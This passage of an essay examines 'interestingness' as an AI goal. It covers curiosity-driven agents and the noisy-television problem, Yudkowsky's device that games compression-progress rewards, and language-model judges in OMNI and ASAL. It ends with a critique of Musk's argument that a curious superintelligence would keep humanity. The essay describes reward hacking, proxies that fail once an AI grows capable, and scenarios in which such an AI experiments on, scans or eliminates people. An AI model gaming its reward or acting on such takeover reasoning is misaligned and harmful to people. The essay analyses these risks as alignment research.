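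Many later systems nevertheless went back to prediction error, and it worked surprisingly well. In the *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), an agent with no reward except curiosity got through more than 11 levels of *Super Mario Brothers*. When curious agents played both sides of the table-tennis game *Pong*, they produced rallies. The object of *Pong* is to end the rally, so what interested the agents was already different from the purpose of the game.

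The same researchers then tested what had mostly been a thought experiment. They put a television in a maze, gave the agent an action that changed the channel, and compared two versions of curiosity with and without the television. It drastically slowed learning, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough. The researchers also warned that the same problem can arise in a world that isn't random. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings, or has too crude a model of them, will be just as surprised by things that a better learner could predict.

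Some remedies work only for some kinds of television. One method is based on features that help to identify the agent's own actions. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this method fails when the agent has a remote control, because its actions then cause the noise. Counting how often the agent has visited each state kept it away from the television in small grid worlds, but is impractical when there are too many states to count. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats watching the television as reward hacking, meaning that the agent collects the reward without doing what the designer wanted. One reward it considers would keep the agent from getting stuck on a television that flips between a few stock pictures, but an infinite series of new pictures could still hold the agent there forever. It also describes a repair that rewards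 the agent when error rises and penalizes it when error falls, so the agent gains a reward by turning to the screen and loses it again by looking away.

In principle, an agent rewarded for compression progress loses interest in both the dark room and the television, since neither offers anything more to learn. But it still takes the agent time to discover that it can learn nothing from a particular screen. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) argues that slow convergence lets noise dominate early exploration and wastes large numbers of samples. Its method, Learning Progress Monitoring, rewards learning progress, much as Schmidhuber did in 1991. The paper still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

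Engineers also use "interestingness" for other quantities. In *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019) use it for how informative the next state would be on average, and note that Schmidhuber means something else. They found that an agent seeking only this quantity would keep seeking the same few outcomes, so they added boredom. They compare the process to a child throwing a ball for a dog. As the dog gets better at guessing where the ball will land, old throws become too easy and the child has to invent new ones. In this analogy, the reward is the dog's improvement. Agents with this kind of boredom built better models of their surroundings than the other curious agents in the study.

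### Guessing what will be interesting

A learner can measure its compression progress only after it has done the learning, which is inconvenient for an agent deciding what to study next. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that defining interest as progress already made also misses part of the everyday meaning of "interesting", since we often call a thing interesting because we feel there is more to discover in it. They therefore redefine interest as a guess about future compression progress, and ask when past progress is a good basis for that guess.

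The answer depends on what kind of world the learner expects. Suppose it expects strings of the same length to be equally likely. Let g be the number of bits by which the most complex explanation it has tried exceeds the last one that helped. Their result is that it should expect to save roughly

2^−(g − 1) bits

more. That is half a bit when g is 2, a sixteenth of a bit when g is 5, and 1/512 of a bit when g is 10. Hope fades exponentially after the last breakthrough. A learner that expects the world to come from short programs should be more hopeful on the same evidence, and one that expects it to come from short *and fast* programs should expect nothing further at all.

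These results concern an ideal search that would take longer than any physical machine could run. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), published four months later, reports experiments on three kinds of universal computation that agree with the theory. Under the 2026 work, the two robots could now disagree even with identical pasts. If they had different expectations about the world, one might reasonably keep studying a stream that the other had given up.

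### A device that makes puzzles

In 2009 Schmidhuber spoke about compression progress at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to *unforeseen maximum*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, he proposed it as the best and most moral goal for an AI, arguing that it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky answered from the audience that the AI would instead build devices that generate a secret key at random, use it to encrypt a monotonous stream of 1s or 0s, and then reveal the key.

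The formula shows why this pays so well. Suppose a device displays a million encrypted 1s. Without the key they look like coin tosses, so the agent needs a million bits to record them. Then the device reveals a key of 256 bits. With a little extra for the instructions, the agent can now reproduce the whole display from about 300 bits, and its reward is

1,000,000 − 300 = 999,700

A million bits of data can yield at most about a million bits of reward, so the device achieves 99.97 per cent of the maximum. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain has room for a lifetime's sensory input at about 100,000 bits a second. At that rate, an agent could solve one of these puzzles every ten seconds. It would struggle to get as much reward from physics, because a physicist either can already predict most of what she sees in ten seconds or will never be able to.

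Even if the agent knows that every display hides a row of 1s, it can't shorten the display until it has the key, so the device must choose the key and hide it. An agent with unlimited computing power would work out the key from the first few hundred bits and gain little from the rest. The device therefore relies on the learner's limits, and in Schmidhuber's theory only a limited learner finds anything interesting.

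This failure differs from the noisy television, where the agent is surprised but learns nothing. With the device, the agent does learn, as the formula measures learning, but about something nobody has any reason to know. Rewarding progress instead of error therefore fixes only the noisy television problem.

The account of the exchange comes from Yudkowsky's side and doesn't include an answer. The New Atlantis (2009) covered the talk live, including the dark room, the music and the caricatures, but mentions neither the questions nor a claim about morality. The written theory is more modest than the one Yudkowsky attacked. In the 2008 paper, Schmidhuber says that many systems have goals besides curiosity, adds the curiosity reward to an external reward for those goals, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity may do harm. Compression progress survives the objection as an aid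 to an agent with another job, provided the reward for that job is large enough to draw the agent away from the device. I see nothing in the formula that would answer the objection if compression progress were an AI's whole purpose.

One might defend the formula as an account of human interest, because it correctly predicts that people wouldn't enjoy the device. A person watching a screen of static never stores its million bits, so the key doesn't save her any storage. This is a good reply, but it implies that the device would be dull to us and enthralling to a machine that follows Schmidhuber's advice to store everything.

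Later work hasn't closed the gap. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) raises two caveats to the principle, and the device produces the kind of pseudorandom data its title refers to, which look random but come from a short program. Herrmann and Schmidhuber worry about artificial data that offer some quick progress and then nothing deeper. That describes a single puzzle well, but a learner that judges by recent progress would have good reason to expect more from a device that has just delivered its thousandth key.

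The general problem is with proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what we want. Someone who asks an AI for smiles may be thinking of happy people, but *unforeseen maximum* describes how the AI could instead cover everything in reach with microscopic smiling faces. Making people happy was the best way to get smiles among the options the designer had in mind, but the AI has more options. It may lack those extra options while it is under development, and so behave well until it becomes more capable. The agents in the maze could only watch a television that the researchers had put there, but a more capable agent could build its own.

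A designer could forbid encryption, but there are many other ways to hide a simple pattern and then reveal it. In *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts that a more capable AI will find whichever option each such ban just fails to cover. The puzzle device is still a thought experiment, as the noisy television was until somebody put a television in a maze.

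### What the formula needs from outside

Schmidhuber writes the interest of data D as I(D, O(t)), where O(t) is the state of an observer at time t. Unlike Yudkowsky's notation for alien boredom, this accounts for what the evaluator has already learned. Once the observer and time are specified, whether the data are interesting is a fact that anyone who could inspect the observer could work out. The two robots therefore don't contradict each other about the signal, just as Mara and Quill didn't about the reef.

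A universal formula can define "interesting" but leave open which things are interesting until someone chooses the observer. In Schmidhuber's own agents, the observer is the agent itself. Herrmann and Schmidhuber allow that all general intelligences, human and artificial, may eventually share a conception of interest. They don't expect this of present systems, whose knowledge and ways of learning are so unlike ours. Even shared knowledge wouldn't be enough to give two minds a shared interest. If both had found the shortest description of everything they had seen, they would agree completely but find none of it interesting, because neither could improve the description.

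The reward also doesn't depend on what the bits are about. A pattern in wallpaper and a pattern in the causes of heart disease earn the same reward if they save the same number of bits. Davis required an interesting theory to have some practical stake, and Grimm thought certain questions deserve anyone's interest, but C has no term for either. Schmidhuber deliberately leaves out other things people care about, such as a song's association with a first kiss. The New Atlantis's reporter objected that admirers of Jackson Pollock enjoy the painting, not some simple equation that might lie behind it.

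Schmidhuber suggests testing the theory by asking people to rate their pleasure as they learn to predict a sequence, to see whether the ratings peak when they are improving fastest. That would be a good test of what causes interest in people. It couldn't show that a saved bit deserves anyone's attention, and he doesn't claim to have a separate argument for that. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he answered a question about the values of future machines by saying that the survivors will define in hindsight which values are good. That view implies that puzzle devices will have been good if the machines that build them outlast everyone else.

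## Programs that borrow the human sense of interest from trained models

Most people would tire of Yudkowsky's puzzle device after a few keys. The compression formula doesn't capture that boredom, and other formulas for interest have failed in similar ways. Researchers in open-ended learning try to build systems that never run out of new tasks or discoveries. Since 2023, some of them have replaced formulas for interest with models trained on human writing and pictures.

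Such a system might learn how people use the word "interesting" well enough to apply it to new cases. It might also pick up average human taste, as far as texts record it, or acquire a motive to seek out whatever is interesting. It could have the first two without the motive, in which case it could use the word perfectly and agree with us about every case without seeking anything out.

### Why the formulas fell out of favour

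Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that measures of interest fail because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. An agent rewarded for novelty can produce trivial variations forever. An agent rewarded for learning progress will avoid static on a screen, but it may still rearrange silverware endlessly, because each new arrangement is slightly different and learnable. Zhang and colleagues compare interest to obscenity, which US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart declined to define, saying he knew it when he saw it.

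They propose using a language model to judge what is interesting. People write a great deal about what fascinates and bores them, so a model trained on that writing should have learned their notion of interest without anyone having to define it.

### How OMNI chooses the next task

OMNI trains an agent on a large set of tasks and has to decide which one it should practise next. For each task, it keeps a running average of the agent's success rate, p_recent. It smooths this again to get a slower average, p_gradual. The two differ when the agent is improving or forgetting, and OMNI measures learning progress as

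LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

The function f magnifies differences between low success rates. LP is about 0.19 when the slow average is 0.1 and the recent one is 0.2, but only about 0.015 when they are 0.8 and 0.9. OMNI favours tasks with high LP, so it spends little time on those the agent has mastered or always fails. The agent doesn't receive LP as a reward, so forgetting things on purpose wouldn't increase its reward.

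OMNI then uses a language model to sort the tasks into interesting and boring. It first labels the task with the highest success rate as interesting, then prompts the model to label which other tasks are boring, given that the agent can already do this one. From the remaining tasks, it adds the one with the highest success rate to the interesting list and prompts the model again, until every task has a label. If the agent can collect wood, for example, the model should reject collecting two or three pieces, and the next interesting task might be placing a table. The model only identifies boring tasks, so a task counts as interesting if the model never rejects it.

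Finally, OMNI multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. Suppose learning progress alone gives "collect five wood" a weight of 0.3 and "place table" a weight of 0.1, so the agent would practise collecting wood three times as often as placing a table. If only collecting wood is boring, its weight falls to 0.0003, and the agent practises placing a table about 333 times as often as collecting wood.

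### What the agents learned

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three simulated worlds. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the building game *Minecraft*, they chose fifteen tasks as interesting, then added 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. BabyAI is a grid of small rooms with 1,364 tasks, made up of instructions such as picking up a key or opening a door. AI2-THOR is a realistic kitchen with an unlimited number of possible tasks. The language model GPT-4 proposed the tasks for this kitchen and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them.

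The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned once its success rate reached 20 per cent in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60 per cent in the kitchen.

| Tasks learned | Random choice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and repetitive | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

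In Crafter, OMNI's agent also learned more of the repetitive tasks than the agent that kept practising them, presumably because skills from other tasks carried over. The language model's choices therefore had at least instrumental value. The kitchen result is harder to interpret, because OMNI may have done better mainly because its tasks were sensible and easy rather than interesting. Both baselines there drew on random sequences of up to ten steps, while GPT-4 suggested tasks like picking up a knife.

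As a further check, Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with an "oracle", a filter meant to pick out tasks people would find interesting. OMNI did nearly as well as the oracle, and they conclude that language models can capture key aspects of human interest. But they designed the oracle themselves and didn't collect ratings. In Crafter it picked out their own fifteen tasks, and in BabyAI every task with a single instruction. The Crafter prompt also gave the language model, GPT-3, three worked examples. In one, an agent that can collect wood should find it boring to collect two or three pieces, and all 90 repetitive tasks were of this kind. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could extend a use of "interesting" from a few examples, as a competent speaker can, but it is weak evidence that GPT-3 shared anyone's taste.

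### An agent that didn't know its synonyms

In a test reported in an appendix, Zhang and colleagues added tasks to Crafter that differed only in wording, such as "gather wood" beside "collect wood". GPT-3 classified these as boring, as a human reader would. But the agent had no knowledge of English and treated the two phrases as unrelated, so it still had to learn that they meant the same thing.

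The agent learned 307 tasks with OMNI in this version, hardly more than the 302 it learned with learning progress alone. With the oracle, which counted the synonyms as interesting, it learned 389. After Zhang and colleagues added a note to the prompt saying that the agent didn't understand synonyms, GPT-3's classifications changed and the agent learned 393 tasks.

GPT-3 had judged the tasks as if a human were going to learn them, much as Fred assumed that the monster shared his taste in women. In Schmidhuber's terms, it used the wrong observer. Somebody had to notice the mistake and describe the right observer, but GPT-3 could then switch to it, which suggests that it had learned a flexible rule for using the word "interesting" as well as a list of things people like.

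Herrmann and Schmidhuber grant that OMNI works in practice, but object that it effectively selects what a human would want to learn next, which may not suit a machine that learns differently. Letting a language model choose its own lessons wouldn't solve the problem either, they argue, because such models have no special insight into what they are about to understand and would have to judge their own prospects as an outside observer would. Adding a sentence to the prompt could fix this only if the person writing it already knew what the machine was ready to learn.

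### Programs that write their own tasks

In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) have the language model write the simulated world as well. The model proposes a task in words, then writes Python code for the surroundings, the reward and a test of success. Before any training, it compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in an archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. An agent controlling a small robot that can drive, turn and jump then practises the remaining tasks. The tasks it learns and the tasks it fails both enter the archive and influence the next proposals.

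In one run with training, the agent learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the model rejected one as uninteresting. Some successes built on earlier ones. For example, after learning to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the agent learned to cross one with both. In longer runs, the researchers skipped the training and assumed the agent would succeed at every task. Starting from three simple tasks, the program eventually proposed clearing bricks, scrap metal and planks from a building site while avoiding a bulldozer.

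Without the judge of interest, the program's tasks were less varied, according to a comparison of their descriptions and code, though this result comes from only three runs of each version. Faldor and colleagues also counted how many tasks were solvable, solved and interesting, and OMNI-EPIC did better on this count too. However, they used a language model to decide which tasks were interesting, which gave an obvious advantage to a program that had already used a language model to throw out dull tasks.

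Fifty participants agreed 72.7 per cent of the time with the program's assessments of whether the robot had completed its task. This figure does not measure whether people would have found the tasks interesting.

### Searching for artificial life

Researchers in artificial life simulate simple systems to study life as it could be, and much of their work is adjusting rules by hand until something lifelike appears. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes ASAL, a program that automates this search. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the internet to turn a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers. Similar pictures get similar lists, and a picture's list should be close to that of a phrase describing it.

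ASAL can search in three ways. In one, the user describes a target, and ASAL looks for a simulation whose pictures match the words. When the targets were "one cell" and then "two cells", it found rules that made a cell copy itself. In another, ASAL looks for a varied collection, in which each simulation's picture is as different as possible from the one most like it. In Lenia, a system of smoothly changing patterns, this produced many previously unseen forms that resemble cells and bacteria seen under a microscope. In simulated flocks of birds, it rediscovered ordinary flocking and found groups that snaked and circled.

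The remaining kind of search is for simulations that keep producing something new. Let z(T) be CLIP's list for the picture at time T, and let ⟨a, b⟩ be the similarity of two lists. ASAL looks for the simulation with the lowest average, over time, of

max ⟨z(T), z(T′)⟩ over all earlier times T′

Each picture is compared with the earlier picture it most resembles. Suppose a simulation produces pictures A, B, C and D. B has a similarity of 0.6 to A. C is very different from B but scores 0.9 because of its similarity to A. D's closest match is B, at 0.7. The average is (0.6 + 0.9 + 0.7) / 3 ≈ 0.73. If identical pictures score 1, a simulation that froze at A would average 1, the worst possible result.

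Kumar and colleagues tried this on a family of grids in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. A rule specifies what happens to a living cell and to a dead one for each count from 0 to 8. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules, few enough to test them all. The best-known rule, John Conway's Game of Life, has fascinated people since 1970 and ranked in the top 5 per cent. This is encouraging, but up to about 13,000 other rules could rank above it.

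### Whose sense of interest ASAL uses

The researchers decided that ASAL should look for novelty. CLIP provides the standard for what counts as the same thing again, and Yudkowsky's pixel aliens differed from us in that standard. CLIP doesn't measure whether anything is interesting.

Kumar and colleagues came close to comparing the two standards when they repeated the search for varied collections with a measure based on raw pixels. The results looked less varied to people. They describe CLIP as a proxy for how humans represent pictures, so ASAL is likely to miss anything that people neither notice nor describe in captions, however much it might interest a different observer.

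They also mention a hypothesis that would make the measure less specific to humans: large models trained on different data may be converging on one representation of the world. If so, an alien's image model might sort pictures much as CLIP does. In their experiments, DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, did only slightly worse than CLIP. But people took and selected the pictures that both models learned from, and the researchers judged variety by human standards, so the comparison doesn't show how a model trained on an alien's pictures would represent the same simulations.

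### As the search moves away from us

Later programs leave more of the choices to models. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), the model Gemma-3 proposes a target for Lenia, ASAL searches for it, and Gemma-3 then proposes another. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), Lu, Hu and Clune had GPT-4o invent tasks for itself, filter out those that weren't interestingly new, attempt the rest and help mark the answers. It tried 5,000 times to invent a task and kept 1,330 of the results. *TerraLingua* (2026) studies open-endedness in ecologies of language-model agents.

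In these programs, models increasingly judge material that other models have made. Zhang and colleagues expect that a generator trained to score well with the judge would eventually, by Goodhart's law, find things that the judge rates as interesting but people don't. They suggest collecting new human ratings during the search. Even without such training, the search may reach areas that no human has written about. Faldor and colleagues think the judge could still do well there, since it has access to the growing archive of discoveries, but they leave this for future research. Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that a language model could tell promising directions from dead ends in such areas.

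The comparisons between models and people mostly concern familiar material or other questions. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025), people and several models, including GPT-4o, said whether images were interesting, and most of the models agreed closely with the people. But almost all the images got a yes. If a person and a model each said yes to 95 per cent of images at random, they would still agree on

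0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent

of them. High agreement on such a set tells us little about whether the model can pick out what people find dull.

People surveyed by Lu and colleagues considered 92.2 per cent of GPT-4o's tasks clear and valid. They largely agreed with the automatic marking, but less so on tasks they rated very difficult. That is a reason for caution about hard material, but the survey covered correctness, not interest. Mishra and colleagues asked about interest and found that the models' average ratings followed people's fairly well, though most models did not reproduce the variety of human opinion. However, the subject was competition mathematics, which is not far from human experience.

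A direct test would be to have people and the judging model rate proposals from early and late in a long run, without knowing their order. If agreement fell steadily over the run, the model's ratings would be moving away from human taste. That wouldn't show whose ratings were right, since people might find the late proposals dull because they couldn't follow them. It also wouldn't show which proposals would teach the machine most, which someone would have to find out by training it on them.

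There is fairly good evidence that these systems can use the word "interesting" as people do, at least for everyday tasks and when someone tells them who the learner is. There is less evidence that they have absorbed average human taste, and most of it comes from material that people made.

### The line of code that does the wanting

None of these experiments tests whether the models have a motive to pursue what is interesting. In Crafter, GPT-3 only labels tasks when OMNI prompts it. The agent earns a point for completing whatever task it is given and never sees the labels. The search favours interesting tasks because the programmers multiplied the weight of the boring ones by 0.001. If they had applied that factor to the interesting tasks instead, OMNI would have given the agent boring tasks, such as collecting seven pieces of wood and then eight, even though GPT-3 would have understood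 "interesting" just as well.

That line also assumes that an interesting task is one to practise. This is safe when the choice is between pickaxes and tables. But people have written a great deal about wars, plagues and murders, and a model that learned average taste from their writing would almost certainly learn that people find these subjects interesting. Mara gave the war an 8, and a program that gave it the same score and used OMNI's rule would start practising war.

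## The claim that a curious AI would keep humanity because it is interesting

The language model in OMNI could label tasks as interesting, but it had no motive to seek them out. Elon Musk wants to build an AI with that motive. He thinks a curious AI would choose to keep humanity, even after the AI became too powerful for people to control.

### What Musk has said

Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023. In a live audio talk that July, he said that the safest AI would be as curious and truthful as possible, because a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, 2023). He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system are probably less interesting than we are. Musk preferred this plan to programming morality into an AI, because the programmers would have to ask whose morality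 to use (quoted in Scott Alexander, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

Musk gave a longer version in February 2026, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison for the Dwarkesh Podcast and Cheeky Pint. He argued that an AI with xAI's mission, to understand the universe, must be curious and must continue to exist, so it would want intelligence to last and spread. In his view, it would also want humanity to continue so that it could find out where humanity will go next. He said he loves Mars but finds it rather boring because it has only rocks.

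Musk called all this probable but not certain. His chatbot, Grok, might fail to follow the mission, but he thought it better to try. He also thought it foolish to assume that people could control machines with a million times the intelligence of all living things. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (July 2026), he expects humans to lose control within ten years.

Musk repeated the argument in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October 2026. According to the Chinese outlet 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he said that a superintelligent AI might have no more interest in ruling us than we have in interfering with chimpanzees in the forest, and that a curious AI might prefer to see humanity develop and settle other planets. But Kiến Thức's *Elon Musk nói 50% khả năng thế giới là mô phỏng*, a Vietnamese report of the same interview, says he added that such an AI might not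 care about human interests.

### Patel's objection

When Musk compared humanity with rocks, Patel said the argument seemed confusing, or merely semantic. He asked whether humans are really the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk answered that they are more interesting than rocks, and Patel replied that they are less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into.

Musk agreed that robots will make up most of what colonises the galaxy, but he gave two reasons for keeping humans too. Eliminating us would free material for only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, and more copies of the same robot would add little of interest. Eliminating us would also destroy the information associated with humanity, so the AI could never see how we might have evolved.

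Patel then suggested that the AI could build a million different kinds of robot and give them their own star systems, while humans stayed on Earth. He had thought Musk was hoping humans would keep control. Musk denied this, and the conversation turned to control. Musk never explained what humans would add to a galaxy full of varied robots.

### The argument in steps

Musk's argument can run as follows.

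1. xAI builds a superintelligent AI whose overriding goal is to understand the universe.
2. An AI with this goal is curious about everything in the universe.
3. A future with humanity is more *interesting* than a future without it.
4. A curious AI prefers the more *interesting* future.
5. So the AI will want humanity to continue.
6. So humanity will prosper.

In step 3, Musk compares people with rocks by a human standard, which is human::interesting in Yudkowsky's notation. Step 4 is plausible only if "interesting" means whatever interests the AI. The conclusion in step 5 therefore follows only if the word picks out the same things for the AI as it does for people, so that the AI ranks the two futures as people do. The comparison with rocks sounds convincing partly because everyone listening to the interview was human, but it gives no reason to expect the AI to agree.

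In 2023 Musk rejected programming morality into AI because somebody would have to choose whose morality it was. He would also have to say whose idea of "interesting" a curious AI would use.

Someone can recognise that a thing deserves attention and still not give it any, like the people who bought Hawking's book and soon put it down. So even if humanity merits interest, whoever is judging, and an AI good at discovering truths would discover this, the AI might still take no interest in humanity.

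Musk could make more of the fact that Grok learned from human writing. Language models can apply "interesting" much as people do, at least to familiar things, so Grok might well rank a city above a rock. Musk seems to think that an AI picks up attitudes from what it reads. According to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’*, he told Isaacson that people should put fewer dystopian AI scenes on the internet. But an AI can use the word correctly without pursuing the things it applies to, and an AI that did act on average human taste would also pursue wars, since people find them interesting.

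### Alternatives to rocks

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Musk compares humanity only with trivial alternatives. An AI that tries to get as much of something as it can will consider every use of the available matter and energy, and a barren planet is one of the worst. Mowshowitz also points out that Musk changes the AI's goal halfway through, from understanding the universe to observing interesting things. These goals can conflict. Mowshowitz remarks that the question "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

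Patel's question, however, is too strict a test of Musk's claim. For a curious AI to keep humanity, humanity only has to be more interesting than whatever the AI could replace it with, not the most interesting thing in the galaxy.

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would fail this easier test too. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that a superintelligence could always find far more interesting uses for our matter and energy. It might build other minds to study, but for almost any set of values, the most fascinating possible minds wouldn't be human. Alexander similarly suggests that after studying humans for a thousand years, an AI might start to find sentient lizard-people more interesting.

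Musk's remark about identical robots doesn't answer this. If the AI cares about variety, as Mowshowitz says, it can make the robots different from each other. Yudkowsky and Soares do assume that the AI could design minds richer than ours without using too many resources. That assumption seems modest, since Musk expects the AI to spread through the galaxy.

### What happens to interesting things

Alexander also argues that being interesting can be dangerous. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he says, but their curiosity usually harms the flies. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing. Or it might find both interesting, and let half of humanity flourish while making the other half suffer as a control group.

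Even an AI that began by studying happy people might not continue. Alexander says scientists have sometimes created colonies of extremely contented rats to see what would happen and, once they found out, gone back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. Schmidhuber's learner similarly loses interest in what it has already learned.

Shin mentions the 1967 short story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, in which a computer kills everyone except five people and tortures them for entertainment. The story satisfies steps 3 to 5 of Musk's argument but not step 6, though it is not evidence about real machines. Musk's own curiosity extends to bad outcomes. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that Musk would want to be there to see the outcome even if it were bad for humanity, though he thinks AI will most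 likely be good for us.

Patel observed that humans try to understand the universe without trying to expand the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. This is some evidence that a much cleverer species may let another live. But human sympathy for the animals had a lot to do with the reserves, and curiosity also led people to keep chimpanzees in laboratories. Musk also wants far more for humanity than people have given chimpanzees, since he wants us to settle other planets.

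Interest might also protect only some people. In December 2026 Musk told *Tablet* magazine that many people seem like NPCs, the scripted background characters in video games. *Elon Musk Says Common People Are Just NPCs With Limited Dialogue Trees* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his example of a shopkeeper who, on hearing that the world is ending, asks whether you want to buy a crossbow. Musk added that the people he meant are "definitely human". But an AI that shared his opinion, and kept people only because they were interesting, would have little reason to keep the people he described.

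It might not need many people in any case. Suppose the AI wants to know what proportion of humans have some trait. In 95 per cent of random samples of n people, the answer will be within about 0.98/√n of the truth. For a million people this is

0.98 / √1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

or a tenth of a percentage point. Keeping the other eight billion would hardly improve the estimate.

Musk could fairly object that a million people don't make a world civilisation, and that he expects the AI to be curious about how the whole of humanity develops. But then the AI would have only one case to observe, and a scientist in that position would want to run several civilisations under different conditions.

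### Whether the AI would be curious at all

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the first two steps. They compare curiosity to the dedication that helps human chess players win. Chess programs win without dedication, and a superintelligence could likewise learn about the world and test hypotheses without feeling fascinated. This continues their argument about alien boredom.

Musk can answer that xAI would deliberately train Grok to be curious, but Alexander doubts that xAI could. Training rewards an AI for its behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. He imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity by digging up Mayan cities and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. It might really want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and have learned to start with the atoms that interest people. Once powerful enough, it could achieve this goal by destroying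 the solar system, because there would be no atoms left to locate.

In another of Alexander's examples, the AI is curious only about things that already exist. It might forbid people to have children, since children would only complicate the world. A third AI measures interest by complexity and prefers random noise to people. Schmidhuber's compression progress avoids that mistake, but Alexander expects most formal definitions of curiosity to give an extremely high score to something else that people find very dull. Yudkowsky's puzzle device is an example.

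Yudkowsky and Soares describe a well-known practical failure in If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk tried changing the instructions and complained that the problem was in the underlying model. This is good evidence that xAI couldn't reliably steer that version of Grok with instructions, but weaker evidence about what better training could achieve.

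Yudkowsky and Soares add that success would be no safer. They think an AI that cared about truth above everything else would kill us, because happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. Patel similarly pointed out in the interview that scientists working for the Nazis and the Soviet Union had discovered new physics, so a mind can be very good at finding some kinds of truth without having values that anyone should want in whoever is in charge. Musk replied that most of them were trapped in the system. That may excuse the physicists, but it doesn't explain why an AI that understood physics would care about people.

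### An argument from information

Musk would have a stronger case if he dropped the word "interesting" and relied on his point about lost information. As far as anyone knows, humanity is the only technological civilisation. An AI that destroyed it too early could not get the original back, and it could not be sure which facts about us would turn out to matter. Musk told the investor Nikhil Kamath, according to The Singju Post's transcript, that the most important questions are probably those we don't yet know to ask. An AI that agreed would be reluctant to destroy the only such civilisation it could study.

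Keeping us would also take little of the energy available to the AI. Musk told Patel that Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. If the AI left us all the sunlight that falls on Earth and collected the rest, it would give up only that fraction. It would only have to expect that living humans would teach it something worth that much energy, even if it didn't share human taste or find us more fascinating than its robots.

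This version answers Patel's complaint about semantics and is a good argument against destroying humanity hastily. But an AI could get information from us in several ways.

| What the AI does | What it could learn | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alone | How one civilisation develops | They carry on |
| Keeps a small reserve | How people live in small groups | Most of them die |
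| Runs experiments | What causes what in human societies | Some flourish and others suffer |
| Scans everyone and runs simulations | How many possible histories would go | The originals die |
| Replaces people with other minds | How those minds behave | They die |

Musk wants the first of these, but the argument from information doesn't favour it, because experiments usually reveal more about causes than watching does. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious AI would scan all humans, get rid of the originals as an inconvenience, and run many simplified simulations that need little computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an AI that values its own history and preserves our brains in amber, or keeps a digital file of how our atoms were arranged. The AI would keep most of the information in either case.

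Musk might reply that a simulation can't reveal where humanity is really going. This is true, but the reply works only if the AI cares more about what really happens to us than about an accurate simulation of what would have happened. The argument again depends on a preference that people have but the AI may not share.

An AI also wouldn't necessarily keep us just because doing so would use few of its resources. An AI that wants as much understanding as possible will put Earth's sunlight to the best use for that goal, however small a share of the total it is. At first, the AI would have no other star systems to draw on. Its chips and power stations would be here, and it would need the same land and electricity as we do. An AI that was content with a great deal of understanding might leave us a planet, but then its moderation would be protecting us at least as much as its curiosity.

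Musk has called his plan the best he can come up with. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Rob Bensinger, who says people could instead call for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. Musk doesn't believe anyone can stop the industry. If he is right, a weak plan may be better than none, but that doesn't make it likely to work.

### Adding human values by name

Musk doesn't rely on curiosity alone. He told Patel that he would remind Grok to expand human consciousness, which would hardly be necessary if that goal followed from the goal of understanding the universe.

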